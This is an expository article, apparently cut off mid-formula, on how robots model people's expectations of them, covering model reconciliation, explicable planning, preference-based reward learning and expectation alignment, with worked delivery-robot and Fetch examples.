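# How robots learn what people expect of them: expert-supplied models, human feedback and preference-based reward learning

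## What a person's model of a robot is and why the robot needs it

A person who works near a robot or gives it orders has ideas about what the robot can do, how its actions turn out and what its goals are. Researchers in human-robot interaction call these ideas the human's mental model of the robot, and treat them much like the model in the robot's own planning software. The person uses this mental model to predict what the robot will do next. When the robot does something else, the person may mistake good behaviour for a fault. Gong and Zhang write in *Explicable Policy Search* that this leads to loss of trust and poorer teamwork.

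A robot that has an estimate of a person's model of it can predict which of its plans will look wrong to that person. An expert can supply the estimate, or the robot can learn it from people's labels, ratings, actions and choices. Learning it is difficult because a person's feedback depends on both what they want and what they believe.

### Two models of one robot

$M_R$ is the model the robot plans with, and $M_R^H$ is what the person believes that model to be. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) applies these symbols to a search-and-rescue scenario. A robot moves through a damaged building while a human commander outside directs it from a map made before the disaster. Some corridors have since closed and new gaps have opened. Only the robot's map includes these changes, so a sensible detour can look like a mistake to the commander.

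The models can differ in more than the map. The robot may have lost a capability, or its goal may have changed. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot that has just received a software update and can now perform complex new manoeuvres. Its user still has the old version in mind and might be alarmed if the robot used every new ability at once.

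In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) call the robot's own model, $M_R$, "executable" because the robot can carry out the plans consistent with it. The person's model of the robot, $M_R^H$, describes what the person expects and may include plans the robot could never carry out. A robot that shares work with a person also needs a third model, of what the person can do and wants to do. When the person only watches, the relevant model is $M_R^H$.

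The robot has no direct access to $M_R^H$. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, distinguish the person's real model from the robot's approximation of it, but use one symbol for both because the robot has only the approximation. The shared symbol works in a definition, but the difference matters in practice because a robot with a wrong approximation will correct misunderstandings that nobody has. They also point out that $M_R$ itself may be wrong, and that a robot can explain its plans only in terms of what its own model contains. The definitions below assume that $M_R$ is true.

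### Planning models, decision processes and a delivery robot

For tasks made of discrete steps whose outcomes are certain, $M_R$ is usually a planning model. It lists the facts that can be true or false, the robot's actions, the initial state, the goal and the cost of each action. Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true (adds) or false (deletes). The robot can perform action $a$ in state $s$ if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the result is the state $(s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$. For example, to lift a parcel, a robot must be next to it with an empty gripper. Afterwards, "holding the parcel" is true and "gripper empty" is false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and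 an optimal plan has the lowest possible cost. Someone who thinks the gripper is too weak for heavy parcels has an extra precondition in $M_R^H$ and will expect a different plan.

Where outcomes are uncertain, researchers use a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, also called the dynamics, that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. A policy assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

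Gong and Zhang give the robot and the person one such process each. The two processes differ only in their dynamics ($T$ for the robot, $T^H$ for the person) and their reward ($r$ and $r^H$). In their example, a drone flies in a heavy wind that the observer on the ground doesn't know about. The observer expects it to fly nearly straight to its destination, but the wind makes that impossible. A wide curve needs fewer sharp turns and is the better route for the drone, but a zigzag probably looks more normal to the observer because it stays closer to a straight line.

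A delivery robot illustrates the same point with simpler numbers. It receives a reward of 100 for a delivery and a penalty of 1 for each step, with no discounting. It can cross a frozen pond in three steps, for a return of 97, or go round over sand in seven, for a return of 93. The robot never slips on ice, so the optimal policy in $M_R$ crosses the pond. The customer has the same reward function as the robot, $r^H = r$, but wrongly believes that the robot has a 50 per cent chance of slipping when it crosses the ice and that a slip carries a penalty of 100. In $M_R^H$ the ice route is therefore worth $97 - 0.5 \times 100 = 47$, so the customer expects the robot to take the sand route. With a believed slip probability of $p$, the ice route is worth $97 - 100p$, so any value of $p$ above 4 per cent makes the sand route look better.

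People don't reliably pick the option that is best by their own estimate, so most methods assume noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann choice. The probability of choosing option $i$ is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta V_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta V_j)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow values. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and with a very large $\beta$ the person almost always picks the best option. If $\beta = 0.1$, the customer who fears the ice picks sand about 99 per cent of the time, while a customer with correct beliefs picks ice only about 60 per cent of the time, because the two values, 97 and 93, are close. Gong and Zhang concede that cognitive biases make this model an imperfect description of people, but defend it as common practice. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) found in *Explicability?*,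 a survey of the field's overlapping terms, that almost all of the related planning work made the stronger assumption that the observer is perfectly rational.

### Adapting the behaviour or explaining it

Explicable behaviour is behaviour close to what the person expects. In the search-and-rescue study Chakraborti and colleagues define it by cost. Write $\pi^*(M)$ for the optimal plan in model $M$, and $C_M(\pi)$ for the cost of plan $\pi$ in that model. The robot's best plan is inexplicable when

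$$C_{M_R^H}(\pi^*(M_R)) > C_{M_R^H}(\pi^*(M_R^H)),$$

that is, when the person, going by their own model of the robot, can think of something cheaper. An explicable plan $\pi$ has $C_{M_R^H}(\pi) \approx C_{M_R^H}(\pi^*(M_R^H))$, and it must also be a plan that the robot can execute in $M_R$. With returns in place of costs, the ice route falls 46 short of the best route in the customer's model ($93 - 47$), and the sand route falls short by nothing.

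Sreedharan and colleagues define an explicability score that drops as a plan gets further from the nearest plan in the set the person expects. They leave open whether distance means extra cost or something else, such as a different set of actions. Whichever measure is used, the person already knows the goal. The survey distinguishes explicability from legibility, which is about revealing which goal the robot has, and from predictability, which is about how easily an observer can guess the rest of a plan from its beginning. In its example, a robot with an arm sticking out moves on a grid. The observer expects it to go straight to the goal, but another path may be better because the arm might hit a wall. After a few moves on that path, the observer may well be able to guess the rest but will still find it odd.

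A robot whose best plan is inexplicable can respond in two ways. It can adapt by choosing a plan closer to what the person expects and accepting some loss in its own model. In the delivery example, it would drive over the sand and give up 4. Or it can keep its best plan and explain it, by telling the customer that its tyres grip on ice. Formally, an explanation $E$ is an update to the person's model that makes the robot's plan optimal in that model too. Chakraborti and colleagues use the term model reconciliation only for explaining. Gong and Zhang also use it for adapting, and this wider sense is more convenient because both responses address the same difference between $M_R$ and $M_R^H$.

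An explanation need not cover every difference between the robot's model and the person's. The commander only needs to know about the blocked corridors that make the detour the best route. To find out whether people explain things this way, Chakraborti and colleagues had students play the robot and explain twelve plans each by marking up a teammate's faulty map. The 12 participants who could mark as much as they liked mostly passed on all the differences between the maps, perhaps because the maps were small enough to make this easy. Another 10 were told to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations matched the smallest update that made the plan optimal. Participants in both groups were surer that map updates were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many in the first group added written remarks. So differences between models seem to be a natural part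 of an explanation, though perhaps not all of it.

The choice between adapting and explaining can itself be put as an optimisation. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti and colleagues have the planner look for a plan and an explanation that together minimise

$$|E| + \alpha \, \bigl|C_{M_R}(\pi) - C_{M_R}(\pi^*(M_R))\bigr|,$$

where $|E|$ is the number of facts in the explanation and $\alpha$ is the weight on the robot's own loss. The plan has to be optimal in the person's model once the explanation has updated it. For the delivery robot, silent sand scores $4\alpha$, and ice with one fact about tyres scores 1. Below $\alpha = 0.25$ the robot should take the sand, and above that it should speak up.

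Circumstances sometimes determine whether a robot should explain its plan or follow the one a person expects. A robot in a collapsed building may have too little bandwidth to explain much. In other cases, the expected plan may be impossible, so the robot can only explain. The expected plan can also be risky if the person doesn't know about a safety constraint. Work on learning explicable behaviour paid little attention to this risk until *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) proposed a method that limits safety risk both during and after learning.

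### Expectation and preference

So far the customer's wishes have matched the robot's reward, and only the beliefs have been wrong. In real feedback, the wishes can differ from the reward too. A preference is the behaviour a person would like the robot to show, and an expectation is the behaviour the person predicts from it. In the survey, Chakraborti and colleagues call the distinction "rather subtle" and illustrate it with a household robot that doesn't vacuum while the residents are asleep. This behaviour could satisfy a preference, if the residents don't want the noise, or an expectation, if they simply assume that nobody would design a robot to vacuum at odd hours.

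The survey adds that the distinction might make no difference to the algorithm, since the robot has to reason with two models either way. That seems right for a robot that already has the person's model, but it is much less convincing for one that has to learn the model, because a learner must generalise to new situations. Suppose the residents go away for a week. Their wish for quiet is no longer a reason not to vacuum at night, but a neighbour with a key who assumes that robots don't vacuum at night will still be just as surprised to find the robot doing it.

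The survey acknowledges that when experimenters ask people to label behaviour according to what they expect, it is hard to be sure that the answers aren't preferences. It describes two of the early studies that learned from human feedback as "noticeably susceptible" to this problem. Careful wording of the question ought to help. *RENEW* (2026), which is about repairing learned simulators with human judgements, contrasts two questions about the same trajectory, in which an agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall. A person asked which trajectory they prefer may choose this one because it is faster, while a person asked which is realistic will reject it because walls are solid.

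In that case the two answers are opposite, so the difference is visible. On the frozen pond they are the same, because the customer expects sand and, asked before the robot sets off, also prefers sand. A second customer might know that the robot never slips but like to see it drive over sand, with a reward $r^H$ that includes a bonus of 50 for doing so. The first customer values sand over ice by $93 - 47 = 46$, and the second by $143 - 97 = 46$. Under noisily rational choice only the difference in value matters, so the two customers choose sand with the same probability, whatever $\beta$ is, and the robot can't tell them apart however often it offers them these two routes.

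The robot should treat the two customers differently, though. A one-sentence explanation about the tyres would persuade the first customer to accept the ice, but it wouldn't change the second customer's preference, so the robot should take the sand for the second. A learner that assumes people's beliefs are correct will conclude that both customers like sand, even though the first prefers a safe crossing of the ice to a drive over sand by 4. Gong and Zhang cite earlier work in which a person's wrong belief about the dynamics skewed the feedback so much that the learner inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences.

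A robot might avoid the problem of mistaken beliefs by asking people to compare trajectories that have already taken place. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) points out that the dynamics play no role in the Boltzmann choice in such comparisons. If the first customer sees one recording of the robot crossing the pond safely and another of it going round over the sand, the values to compare are 97 and 93, and the risk of a slip no longer matters.

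It works only if people judge nothing but what is on the screen. A customer might watch a clean crossing, put it down to luck and still choose the sand. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which people's mistaken ideas about the dynamics affected their feedback, whether they gave pairwise preferences, made corrections or decided to switch the robot off. The mathematical point is still correct, but it assumes an idealised judge, and the trial is a good reason to doubt that ordinary people behave like one.

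### Where the robot can get the person's model

When a robot only has to move from one place to another, the designer can build in what people expect, because it is reasonable to assume they expect a short, fairly straight path. Tasks with many steps have no such default, and people's expectations of them vary widely. A model learned from a crowd is therefore unlikely to be much use with one particular person, according to the survey.

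The remaining options are to have someone write the model down or to learn it from feedback. Gong and Zhang consider it possible to recover the believed dynamics $T^H$ and the reward $r^H$ jointly, but impractical in real domains because there are too many quantities to estimate. The other methods in the table recover less or rely on a stronger assumption about the person.

| Route | The person supplies | The robot obtains | Main assumption |
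|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written model | Actions, effects, costs and goals as the user supposedly sees them | $M_R^H$ itself, perhaps with doubtful parts marked | The expert knows what the user believes |
| Labels and ratings | Labels for actions, or scores for whole plans | A score for how expected a plan looks | Raters report expectations, and other users share them |
| Actions | Demonstrations or control inputs | $T^H$, or $T^H$ and $r^H$ together | The person acts noisily rationally under $T^H$ |
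| "Which do you prefer?" | Choices between pairs of trajectory segments | A reward function that predicts the choices | $T^H$ is correct, or has no influence on the answer |
| "Which is more expected?" | Choices between pairs of trajectories | A surrogate reward $u^H$ that stands in for believed dynamics and expected policy together | Answers reflect expectation, and the robot can do without separating the two parts |

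## Models and reward functions that people write down

The most direct way to give a robot an estimate of $M_R^H$ is for someone to write it down. This is easiest when the person and the robot start with the same information. In search and rescue, the commander and the robot both start with the old map of the building. The robot can keep a copy of that map as its estimate of what the commander believes, and treat every change it finds as a possible misunderstanding. The estimate stays accurate as long as the commander hears nothing from anyone else.

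Without a common starting point, an expert has to describe what users believe about the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their book that watching people do the task themselves reveals how they see their own abilities and goals, not the robot's. This shortcut would only work for users who assume the robot is just like them.

### An action with preconditions the user doesn't know

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give an example with Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. If it doesn't, it can topple over. This isn't obvious to a new user, so the two models contain different versions of the same actions:

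| Action | In the robot's model $M_R$ | In the user's model $M_R^H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | Requires: robot at A, arm tucked, torso lowered | Requires: robot at A |
| Tuck | Result: arm tucked and torso lowered | Result: arm tucked |
| Crouch | Result: torso lowered | Result: torso lowered |

The robot has to carry a block to another location. Its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block. The user expects the same plan without the tuck, which looks to the user like a wasted step.

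The fact that moving requires a tucked arm is alone enough to explain the plan, because once the user knows it, no shorter plan is possible in their model. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because in their model tucking doesn't lower the torso and the robot should crouch as well. A longer explanation, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it, avoids this problem. The user can then see that some preparation is necessary and that no way of doing it is shorter than tucking, and nothing else they learn about the differences in the table will change that. The shortest explanation that makes the plan optimal in the user's model is called "minimally complete", and the shortest one that also keeps it optimal whatever else they learn is called "minimally monotonic", though in this example the two share no facts.

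To find a minimally complete explanation, the robot starts from $M_R^H$ and changes one fact at a time to match $M_R$. After each change, it checks whether its plan is optimal in the changed model. Each check requires solving a planning problem, so the search can take a long time when the models differ in many places.

The robot can also plan its actions and explanations together. Sreedharan and colleagues' book has an example in which a robot can move between two points only if the path is clear, while the user thinks it can drive through any debris. Their method gives the planner two copies of each fact, one for the real state of the world and one for the user's belief about it. It also adds an action for telling the user that the path must be clear. An ordinary planner can then compare costs to decide when to speak, just as it does to decide when to move.

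### Incomplete models and questions

An expert will usually be sure of some parts of a user's model and unsure of others. Sreedharan and colleagues represent this with an annotated model, in which the expert marks some preconditions, effects, starting facts or goals as merely possible. If there are $k$ of these possible conditions, the annotated model stands for $2^k$ candidate models, one for each combination. Each possible condition $f$ also has a probability $p(f)$ of being in the user's real model. The probability of a candidate $M$ is

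$$P(M) = \prod_{f \in M} p(f) \prod_{f \notin M} \bigl(1 - p(f)\bigr),$$

where both products run over the possible conditions only. The formula treats the conditions as independent. That's a strong assumption, since someone who has read about the arm in the manual has probably read about the torso too.

Suppose an expert estimates that a Fetch user has a 30 per cent chance of knowing about the arm, a 20 per cent chance of knowing that moving requires a lowered torso, and a 50 per cent chance of knowing that tucking lowers the torso. This gives eight candidate models. If the robot says nothing, the probability that its plan is optimal in the user's model is 0.34. If it mentions the arm, the probability rises to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that the user knows the torso must be lowered but not that tucking lowers it. If the robot also mentions that tucking lowers the torso, its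 plan is optimal in all eight models. Sreedharan and colleagues call this probability the robustness of an explanation, and they call an explanation with a robustness of 1 "conformant".

Checking every candidate model would be slow, but checking two extreme ones is enough. The most permissive model leaves out all the doubtful preconditions and includes all the doubtful helpful effects, which makes the goal as easy to reach as possible. The most restrictive model does the opposite. A plan that works in the restrictive model works in every candidate, and if the permissive model allows no better plan, no candidate does. A plan that passes both tests is therefore optimal in every candidate.

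A conformant explanation often includes things the person already knows. In one search-and-rescue example, the robot is unsure about four points: whether the commander thinks each of two paths is usable, whether the commander knows that the robot can't use its hands, and whether the commander knows that clearing rubble takes hands. These give sixteen possible models of the commander's beliefs, and the explanation that covers them all contains three facts, one of which the commander already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues expect such redundancy to annoy people and perhaps reduce their trust.

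The robot can avoid this by asking a question first. In the Fetch example, it could ask the user whether they think it has to lower its torso before moving. A "no" rules out four of the eight candidates, and for the remaining four the robot only needs to mention the arm. If the user says "yes", the other four remain, and the robot only needs to say that tucking lowers the torso. Either way, the user hears one fact instead of two but has to answer a question first. Sometimes the answer makes any explanation unnecessary. In another example, the robot asks the commander whether they know that a certain path has collapsed. The commander says yes, and the plan is optimal in every model that is still possible.

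A robot that plans its questions in advance has to weigh the possible answers. The method in the 2021 article scores a question by the cost of the better outcome plus $\gamma$ times the cost of the worse one (this $\gamma$ is unrelated to the discounting of rewards). Both outcomes count fully when $\gamma = 1$, while at $\gamma = 0$ the robot considers only the better outcome and ignores how much it would have to explain otherwise. The article also raises an ethical problem. A robot that asks questions in order to say less uses what the person doesn't know, which one could call lying by omission.

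The same technique works when several people are watching. Suppose the robot has to fetch tools from a colleague inside the damaged building. The commander outside expects the robot to go all the way to the colleague. The colleague expects it to meet him part of the way and then take a long detour, because he thinks a corridor is blocked. The robot's best plan is to meet him somewhere else. To find one explanation for both people, the robot treats the conditions that their models share as certain and those found in only one model as possible. This is convenient, but it can make the explanation longer than necessary because it also has to cover combinations of conditions that neither person believes. If the two models differ in five places, there are 32 candidates, and 30 of them are such combinations. Sreedharan and colleagues let the application determine whether the robot should give everyone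 the same explanation or tailor one to each person.

A designer who knows nothing about a particular user can assume that the user's model is the robot's model with some facts missing. In the extreme case, the user's model is empty and the user thinks every plan is possible. If the user asks why the robot didn't do something else, and that alternative wouldn't have worked, the robot reveals the fewest facts needed to show this. According to Sreedharan and colleagues' book, this works even if the user knows more than the designer assumed. It is less suited to users who have false beliefs. The robot can still show them why their alternative fails, but they may also doubt steps in the robot's own plan, and the robot then has to answer questions about those steps separately.

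### A test with human commanders

All these methods assume that people can use facts about a robot's model to judge its plans. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this in the second half of the study in which students explained plans by marking up maps. In this half, 27 participants played the commander. Each saw twelve maps that might be out of date, each with a plan from the robot, and had to decide whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also give up 5 points for an explanation or skip a map without losing points. Participants received 10 dollars for taking part and up to 10 more for high scores.

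When participants asked about one of the robot's optimal plans, they got one of three explanations at random: all the differences between the maps, only the differences that concerned actions in the plan, or the smallest set of differences that made the plan optimal. The great majority then gave the right answer. That result is less impressive for the first and last kinds, because they always came with an optimal plan, so anyone who simply trusted the robot would have been right. The explanations that covered only the actions in the plan are a better test, because on some maps they showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best one. Participants mostly noticed the difference. In the questionnaire afterwards, most agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

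The study also shows how much doing what people expect can add to the cost of a robot's plan. Plans that were optimal for the robot cost 5.5 on average and needed an explanation with 2.5 facts. Plans that were optimal on the participant's own map needed no explanation but cost 16. A compromise between the two cost 8.5 and needed one fact. Even when a plan was optimal on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to people being imperfect planners. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so a robot might have to learn for each user how to weigh explaining against the cost of its plans.

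The experimenters drew both maps themselves, so they knew exactly what each participant believed about the building. The results are good evidence that explanations work when $M_R^H$ is right, but they do not show how often an expert would describe a real user correctly.

### What a written reward function reveals

People who give a robot a task often write a reward function for it, and what they write depends on how they think the robot will respond. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat the reward function as evidence of the outcome the user has in mind. They assume the user chose it because, according to the user's own model of the robot, it will produce that outcome. Once the user has written $r$, the robot's model and the user's model share the same reward, but their dynamics, $T$ and $T^H$, can still differ.

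Mechergui and Sreedharan describe the outcome in terms of how often the robot visits each state. For a policy $\pi$, let $x^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $x^\pi(s)$ be the sum of this over all actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for instance, a single visit after two steps counts as 0.81. An expectation is then a limit on the visits to some set of states $S_e$,

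$$\sum_{s \in S_e} x^\pi(s) \;\;\mathcal{O}\;\; k,$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is one of $<, >, \le, \ge$ and $=$, and $k$ is a number. "Never enter this room" means that visits to the room equal 0, and "get to the door" means that visits to the door are greater than 0. The expectation set contains everything of this kind that the user has in mind. These expectations are partly preferences, since they describe what the user wants from the robot. The two coincide here because the user has chosen a reward that they think will make the robot do what they want.

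Mechergui and Sreedharan give two reasons why users don't simply list their expectations. First, a reward function can be a few lines of code even when the full list would be enormous. Second, users leave out things that they think can't happen, so someone who thinks a robot can't jump won't tell it to stay off the table.

A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy that the user thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations in the user's model. It is misspecified if, in the robot's model, at least one optimal policy breaks at least one expectation. A reward function can be both. Suppose the customer with the frozen pond expects the delivery robot to reach the door and to stay off the ice. They write down the rewards and penalties from the earlier example, which favour the sand route in their model, so the reward function is human-sufficient. But it is also misspecified,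 because the ice route is better by 4 in the robot's model and the robot drives across the pond.

The customer could have prevented this with a penalty of 5 for driving on the pond, which would make the sand route better in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan's Theorem 1 states that some cases have no such remedy because every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. Their proof uses a robot with two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can't act after reaching either. The supervisor wants the safe state but is wrong about which switch leads to it, believing, for example, that it is the left one when it is really the right.

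In this formalism, each reward is attached to a state and an action, and the robot can only press left or press right. If the supervisor gives pressing left the higher reward, the robot presses left and ends up in the unsafe state. If both actions have the same reward, pressing left is still one of the robot's optimal policies, and one bad optimal policy is enough to make the reward misspecified. If pressing right has the higher reward, the robot avoids the unsafe state, but the supervisor would never write this reward because in the supervisor's model pressing right leads to the unsafe state.

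The proof is correct, but the example depends on what the supervisor can reward. If they could reward the robot for reaching the safe state instead of for pressing a switch, the same reward function would work in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan reward only states in their own experiments. So the theorem is a good reason not to assume that a common reward function always exists, but it doesn't show that one is usually missing.

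Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017. As Mechergui and Sreedharan describe it, the method treats the written reward as a clue to the user's true reward and looks for a single reward function that is correct both in the environment the user had in mind and in the real one. No such function exists in the two-switch example, although the supervisor's expectations (reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one) carry over unchanged. Mechergui and Sreedharan accept that recovering the reward is enough when that reward leads to the same pattern of state visits in both models.

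### From the reward back to the expectations

To recover the expectations, Mechergui and Sreedharan restrict the problem to states that the robot has to visit (goal states) and states that it has to avoid (forbidden states). They also assume that the user expects the robot to follow an optimal policy. Looking for states with high and low rewards isn't enough to find the goal and forbidden states, because people also use rewards to steer the robot along the way, and they may give no reward to states that they think the robot is bound to reach or can't reach.

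The method instead uses the optimal policies in the user's model to find candidates for forbidden states and goals. The candidates for forbidden states are those that no optimal policy visits, because the user would have written a different reward if an optimal policy visited a forbidden state. The candidates for goals are the states that every optimal policy visits, because an optimal policy can't miss a goal.

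Linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints, can find both sets. The first program finds the best value $V^*$ that is possible in the user's model:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\, T^H(s \mid s',a').$$

Here $\delta(s,s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. For every state $s$, the constraint ensures that the robot can visit $s$ only if it started there or came from another state.

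The robot then runs two tests on each state $s_i$:

- To find out whether $s_i$ could be forbidden, it solves the program again with the value fixed at $V^*$ and a bonus for visiting $s_i$. If the solution still doesn't visit $s_i$, no optimal policy does, and the state is a candidate.
- To find out whether $s_i$ could be a goal, it fixes the value at $V^*$ and sets the visits to $s_i$ to zero. If the program has no solution, every optimal policy visits $s_i$, and the state is a candidate.

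The last program uses the robot's own dynamics $T$ and looks for a policy that visits all the candidate goals and none of the candidate forbidden states. Each candidate has a variable $d_i \ge 0$ for the amount by which the policy falls short, and the program minimises the total:

$$\min \sum_i d_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s_i) = d_i \ \text{(candidate forbidden states)}, \quad x(s_j) + d_j \ge \varepsilon \ \text{(candidate goals)},$$

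together with the same constraint on visits as before, but with $T$ in place of $T^H$. In the published version the right-hand side for goals is 0 and not a small positive number $\varepsilon$. Every policy meets that condition, so the program needs something like $\varepsilon$ to work as intended.

If all the $d_i$ are zero, the robot has a policy that is guaranteed to meet the user's expectations, whatever they are. If some are positive, the robot asks the user whether it needs to avoid or visit each of those states. If the user says yes, the candidate becomes a firm constraint; otherwise the robot removes it. The robot then solves the program again and stops when it has found a policy, run out of candidates, or established that no policy can meet the firm constraints.

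In the delivery example, the pond is a candidate forbidden state, and the sand and the door are candidate goals. The robot can also take the sand route in its own model, so it does so without asking and never learns whether the customer minds the ice. The final program doesn't include the written reward, so the robot gives up its 4 points even if the customer would have been happy with either route. It would ask about the pond only if something blocked the sand route.

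### The benchmark results and what they assume

Mechergui and Sreedharan ran the method on five kinds of grid world, in four sizes each and with five random versions of each size. The simulated user had a wrong idea of the grid in every case, such as misplaced obstacles or a movable walkway that they didn't know about. A rival method that also asks questions, minimax-regret querying, didn't solve a single problem within the limit of 30 minutes. The results for the largest grids were as follows:

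| Domain | Grid | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations violated by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

The robot asks few questions on grids with up to 144 cells, but in the worst case it would have to ask about every state. The method is guaranteed not to violate any expectations as long as its assumptions hold.

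The comparison with inverse reward design is much less informative. The version in the experiment leaves out the original's central step, working out how probable different reward functions are. Instead, it gives a high reward to every candidate goal and a negative reward to every candidate forbidden state. It also can't ask questions, while the other method gets a correct answer to every question it asks. So the last column mainly shows what goes wrong when a robot treats every candidate as a real expectation. No people took part in the experiment. The program looked up the answers in the task definition, whereas a real user might find it hard to say whether a robot "needs" to visit a particular square.

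The most important assumption is that the robot already knows $T^H$. Mechergui and Sreedharan justify this by pointing to existing work on learning people's beliefs about dynamics. If the robot has the wrong $T^H$, the guarantee fails, and nothing alerts the robot to it. Suppose the robot wrongly assumes that the customer knows about its tyres. The best policy under that model crosses the ice, so the pond isn't a candidate forbidden state. The robot drives over it without asking, and the customer is upset. A robot with several candidate models of the user could find the candidate forbidden states for each model and combine them. It would have to ask more questions, but the guarantee would hold if one of the models was right.

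Real users may also be unable to work out which policy is optimal for the reward they have written. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a variant for noisily rational users that considers all policies above a certain value instead of only the best ones. This variant can rule out fewer states, so it too is likely to require more questions.

### Effort, errors and the individual user

An expert who writes down $M_R^H$ has to go through every action and decide what users believe about its preconditions, effects and cost. This is little work when a rescue robot's commander has an old map, but it would be a lot for a household robot with hundreds of actions, and someone would have to do it again after each software update.

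The expert will also make mistakes, and some have worse results than an unnecessary explanation. If the expert overlooks a misunderstanding, the robot will surprise people and won't detect that an explanation is needed. Marking parts of the model as uncertain only helps with the parts the expert doubted, because a false belief that never occurred to the expert isn't in any of the $2^k$ candidates.

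Users who write reward functions make mistakes too. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite earlier research that found misspecified rewards are common even when the code has no errors. Their method doesn't deal with coding errors. If a user types a minus sign by accident, the robot will take the resulting reward function as evidence of what the user expects and base its questions on it.

A language model could do some of the expert's work by drafting a description of what users are likely to believe or by answering the robot's questions in a user's place. This would save time, but developers would still have to check the model's answers against those of real users, as they would with an expert's.

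Even a careful description usually describes a typical user. In the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues mention that generic user models are a common problem whenever companies release software to the public. For example, an expert might write that customers don't trust the robot on ice. That may be true of most customers but wrong for a neighbour who has watched the robot cross the frozen pond every morning for a month.

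## Learning which plans look right from labels and ratings

An expert's description of a typical user may be wrong about the person watching the robot. A robot can avoid some of this guesswork if people look at its plans and say which parts seem odd. It then needs only a function that predicts their answers for new plans, not $M_R^H$ itself. Subbarao Kambhampati and his co-authors developed three such methods between 2015 and 2019, though one still relies on a written $M_R^H$.

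### Labelling each action with a task

People make sense of behaviour by giving it a purpose, so that a series of arm movements becomes "picking up the cup". Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, assume that an action looks odd when an observer can't say which task it serves. Their planner looks for a plan $\pi$ that minimises

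$$C_{M_R}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi^H),$$

where $\pi^H$ is the plan the person expects and $\alpha$ is the weight on the difference between the two plans. The robot doesn't know $\pi^H$, so it replaces the distance with a score based on the labels that people would give to $\pi$.

An observer follows the plan one action at a time, without seeing what comes later. For each action, they choose the task it seems to serve from a fixed list, and the task they expect next. An action may serve several tasks. If it seems to serve none, its label is empty and it counts as inexplicable. Write $L_i$ for the set of tasks that action $i$ serves, with $i = 0$ for the start, before the robot has done anything. A plan with $N$ actions has two scores:

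$$\text{explicability} = \frac{\#\{i \ge 1 : L_i \neq \emptyset\}}{N}, \qquad \text{predictability} = \frac{\#\{i \ge 0 : |L_i| = 1 \text{ and the prediction is right}\}}{N+1}.$$

A prediction is right if it matches the next label that differs from the current one, or if the observer expects no further task at this step or any later one.

Suppose a rover starts next to a box and has to put it in a store one square to the west. It also has to visit the square to the east, for a reason the observer doesn't know. An observer might label its five actions like this:

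| Step | Task it seems to serve | Task expected next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | Collect |
| 1. Load the box | Collect | Store |
| 2. Drive east | None | None |
| 3. Drive back | Store | None |
| 4. Drive west to the store | Store | None |
| 5. Unload the box | Store | None |

Four of the five actions have a task, so the explicability score is 0.8. For predictability, the start counts as right because collecting comes next, as expected. Loading counts as wrong because the observer expected storing and the next label is empty. The drive east has no task, so it can't count as right. The last three steps are right, which gives $4/6$, or about 0.67. A stricter observer could also assign no task to the drive back, since it only undoes the previous step, and explicability would fall to 0.6.

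The robot can't ask people to label every plan it considers, so it learns to predict their labels with a conditional random field. This is a statistical model that labels a whole sequence at once. The same action can serve different tasks depending on what surrounds it: a drive before loading is probably part of collecting, and a drive after loading is probably part of storing. For a plan with features $x$ and a possible labelling $y$, the simplest version has the form

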